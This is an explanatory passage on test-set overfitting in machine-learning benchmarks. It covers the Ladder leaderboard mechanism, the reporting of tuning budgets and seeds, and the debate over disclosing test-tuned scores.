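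Hidden labels also don't stop people from learning from the scores. The attack with random answer sheets needs nothing else. Competition organisers therefore limit how often people can submit and sometimes round the scores. Blum and Hardt considered these measures poorly understood and designed the Ladder to replace them. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Choose a step size, for example one percentage point.
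2. Score the first submission on the hidden labels and publish the score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Score each later submission, but publish the new score only if it beats the published one by more than a step.
4. Otherwise show the old score again, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

In the bird example, Method A's test scores at the three learning rates were 81.6, 82.1 and 82.9. With a step of one point, the Ladder publishes 82 after the first submission and keeps that score, because neither later score is above 83. For Method B, with scores of 80.9, 83.4 and 82.4, the Ladder publishes 81 and then 83. An ordinary leaderboard would end with 82.9 for Method A and 83.4 for Method B.

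The guarantee comes from how little the entrant learns. With a step of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of models the proof has to cover. For k submissions and n test examples, the published score differs from the true accuracy of the best submission so far by at most about

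(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

apart from a constant factor. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n).

The Ladder's guarantee is an improvement but still loose. With 50,000 test examples, 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, its formula puts the published score within about 10 points of the true value with 95% probability. The standard guarantee allows errors of 33 points if the leaderboard publishes every score and each submission may depend on earlier scores, and one point if the list of submissions is fixed in advance.

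Choosing a good step size before a competition is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. It publishes a score only if the improvement over the previous best is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two submissions. This threshold is one standard error of the difference, a lenient test that a new submission would pass by luck about 15% of the time. They call the test a heuristic because an entrant who adapts to earlier scores violates its assumptions.

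This version withstood their attack with only a small bias. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Within the top ten, only places five to eight changed, and the changes were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does not disrupt an ordinary competition.

Participants with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also needs an organiser who keeps the labels secret, so it can't help with the many benchmarks whose test labels anyone can download.

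### Reporting how much tuning took place

For those benchmarks, readers depend on what researchers disclose. Zhang and Zhao recommend reporting how many candidates a search evaluated (K), which their own software had not recorded. With K and the size of the test set, a reader can calculate their rough screen, σ√(2 ln K), and compare the claimed lead with it. On 78% of their 382 classification datasets, the gap between their system and its best rival was smaller than this figure.

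They also suggest checking the code by counting how often a number computed from the test data feeds into a decision. They recommend that this happen once, for the final evaluation. They also advise reporting the time each system actually used as well as its time limit.

The tuning budget K should also count the seeds and epochs the researcher compared on the test set. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter on every benchmark, accounting for 24% to 32% of the total importance, but the seed accounted for 16% to 28%. If a paper reports trying ten learning rates but omits the five seeds tried with each, it understates K by a factor of five.

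Publishing every test score gives readers more information than publishing K. They can see whether the best score is well above the others or close to many of them. They can also correct for unequal numbers of configurations. If one method was tested with 100 random configurations and another with only three, a reader can repeatedly draw three of the 100 scores at random, average the best score from each draw, and fairly compare that average with the other method's best score. This does not work for a manual search, because later configurations depend on earlier ones.

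Reporting validation scores next to test scores also helps. According to van der Goot, EMNLP 2020, a large conference on natural language processing, asked authors to do this. Weng (2023), in *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading*, treats a test error below the validation error as a reason to suspect selection on the test set. This is weak evidence by itself, because an easier test set or refitting on more data can also make the test error lower.

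DomainBed's designers wanted oracle results to be labeled. The label matters most when a later paper copies the numbers. It has to be in the results table, because a note in the appendix won't be copied with the table. Tschalzev and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen configuration with the one that scored best on the test set, but only for debugging. The comparison shows whether validation is leading to poor choices, and it does no harm if the researcher doesn't use it to develop the method.

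### What the two sides claim

Most textbooks and courses forbid tuning on the test set. Fleuret's deep learning lecture slides, *Proper evaluation protocols*, say that it "should be avoided at all costs". *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) explains that when test scores guide the next model, the test set becomes part of training and no longer measures how the model will do on new data. Lones therefore advises researchers to use the test set once, for a single final model. To compare methods, Lones advises them to implement all the methods themselves and tune each to the same degree, because published figures may come from different data or unequal tuning. Lones also warns that a community can overfit a shared benchmark's test set even if each member uses it only once.

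Weng goes further and calls selection on the test set misconduct, equivalent to testing on training data. The argument uses a deliberately useless classifier that memorises its training examples and guesses labels at random for everything else. If there are l possible labels and k items to guess, one set of guesses is entirely correct with probability 1/l^k. Someone who keeps trying new seeds will therefore eventually report zero errors on any test set they have.

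The proof is correct, but it puts no limit on the number of tries. With two labels and 1,000 items, the chance of guessing every label correctly is about one in 10^301. In the worked example with 1,000 test photographs, 30 tries raised a score by one to three points. The theorem is a good reason to ask how many models a researcher trained, but it doesn't show that typical test-tuned scores are meaningless. Weng's paper doesn't cover evidence of actual misconduct.

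Weng also objects to reporting only the model with the best validation score, because this hides the worse ones. Weng wants papers to report at least the average, best and worst errors of all the trained models. Part of this objection is fair, because a lucky seed may not help the next person who trains the method. But a test set that played no part in the choice still gives an unbiased score for the chosen model. Averaging over several seeds at the chosen configuration is more informative than averaging over every configuration, which would include learning rates that no sensible user would keep.

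Fregonara and colleagues accept that test tuning inflates scores and that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one is unfair. But they argue that researchers can reasonably compare test-tuned models with each other if they disclose the tuning, because rankings hardly changed in their experiments when every method was test-tuned. They say they want to let researchers admit to the practice and compare new results with older test-tuned ones, without making test tuning normal.

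Neither side of the dispute defends a test-tuned score, disclosed or not, as an estimate of accuracy on new data. They disagree about whether disclosed test-tuned scores can be used to rank methods.

### Three difficult cases

**Unequal budgets.** In the earlier example with 1,000 test items, a method tuned on the test set with 100 configurations scores about 0.9 points higher than an equally good method tuned with three. An accurate note that both were tuned on the test set would not reveal this advantage. The evidence from Fregonara and colleagues covers only equal budgets. Disclosure has to include K, the number of configurations tried, for every method, as Weng demands.

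Lones's rule removes the false lead here but does not make the comparison completely fair. Even with validation data, trying 100 configurations will usually find a better setting than trying three, so the method that was tuned more keeps a real but unfair advantage. Lones therefore also asks for equal tuning.

**Adaptive search.** The same evidence is also limited to random search, a serious gap because so many researchers tune by hand. In an adaptive search such as hand tuning, readers can no longer use K to judge how large the bias could be. Publishing the scores in the order they were obtained would help readers judge the bias, but not correct for it. Tuning on validation data works much better here, because the final score on an untouched test set remains unbiased however closely the search fits the validation set. For adaptive searches, the evidence so far does not support treating disclosed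 test tuning as harmless.

**A newcomer facing test-tuned results.** The last case is the hardest for the strict rule. A researcher tunes a new method properly, but its rivals' published scores were tuned on the test set. In the same example, an equally good rival that reported the best of 30 configurations by test score would lead by about 1.2 points, and reviewers may reject the paper because of a gap that selection bias created.

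Lones proposes re-running the rival methods. This is the most reliable solution, but with four rivals and 30 configurations each it takes 120 extra training runs, and some rivals may have no working code. Fregonara and colleagues propose tuning the new method on the test set too and disclosing it. This requires no extra training runs, but if the researcher reports only that score, readers don't get an unbiased estimate of the method's performance. The researcher also needs to know how many configurations were tried for each rival, which older papers seldom report.

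A researcher can report two scores from one hyperparameter search. During the search, she records each configuration's validation and test scores, as Zhang and Zhao did. This takes one extra round of predictions per model. The main result is the test score of the configuration with the best validation score. A second column, labelled as test-tuned, gives the best test score of any configuration, for comparison with published test-tuned results.

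In the bird example, suppose the published score for Method A is 82.9, the best of three test-set results. Method B's validation-tuned score is 82.4, so B seems to trail by 0.5. Its test-tuned score is 83.4, so B leads by 0.5 when both methods are tuned on the test set. If both of B's scores are reported, readers can see both comparisons and still have 82.4 as the fair estimate of B's accuracy.

This only works if the researcher does not look at the second column until the method is finished. If she changes the method after seeing it, the first column is no longer unbiased either. She also has to match the rival's tuning budget, or say that she could not find out what it was.

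The case also shows that disclosure could have side effects. If reviewers accept labelled test tuning, researchers have less reason to set aside validation data, and the labelled column could become the one that everybody quotes. If reviewers reject it, researchers have a reason not to disclose it. None of the studies in this dispute measured how authors or reviewers would react.

### What a paper without a validation set should state

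- Which data produced each reported score, and why there was no validation set.
- Where each hyperparameter value came from. If it came from an earlier paper, say which data that paper tuned on.
- How many configurations each method had, rivals included, counting seeds, epochs and prompts compared on the test set.
- Whether the researcher fixed the list of configurations before seeing any test score or used earlier scores to choose the next one.
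- All the test scores from the search, together with the size of the test set.
- The average and spread over several new seeds at the chosen configuration.
- Which rival scores come from new runs and which from other papers, with "test-tuned" or "tuning unknown" beside the number in the results table.
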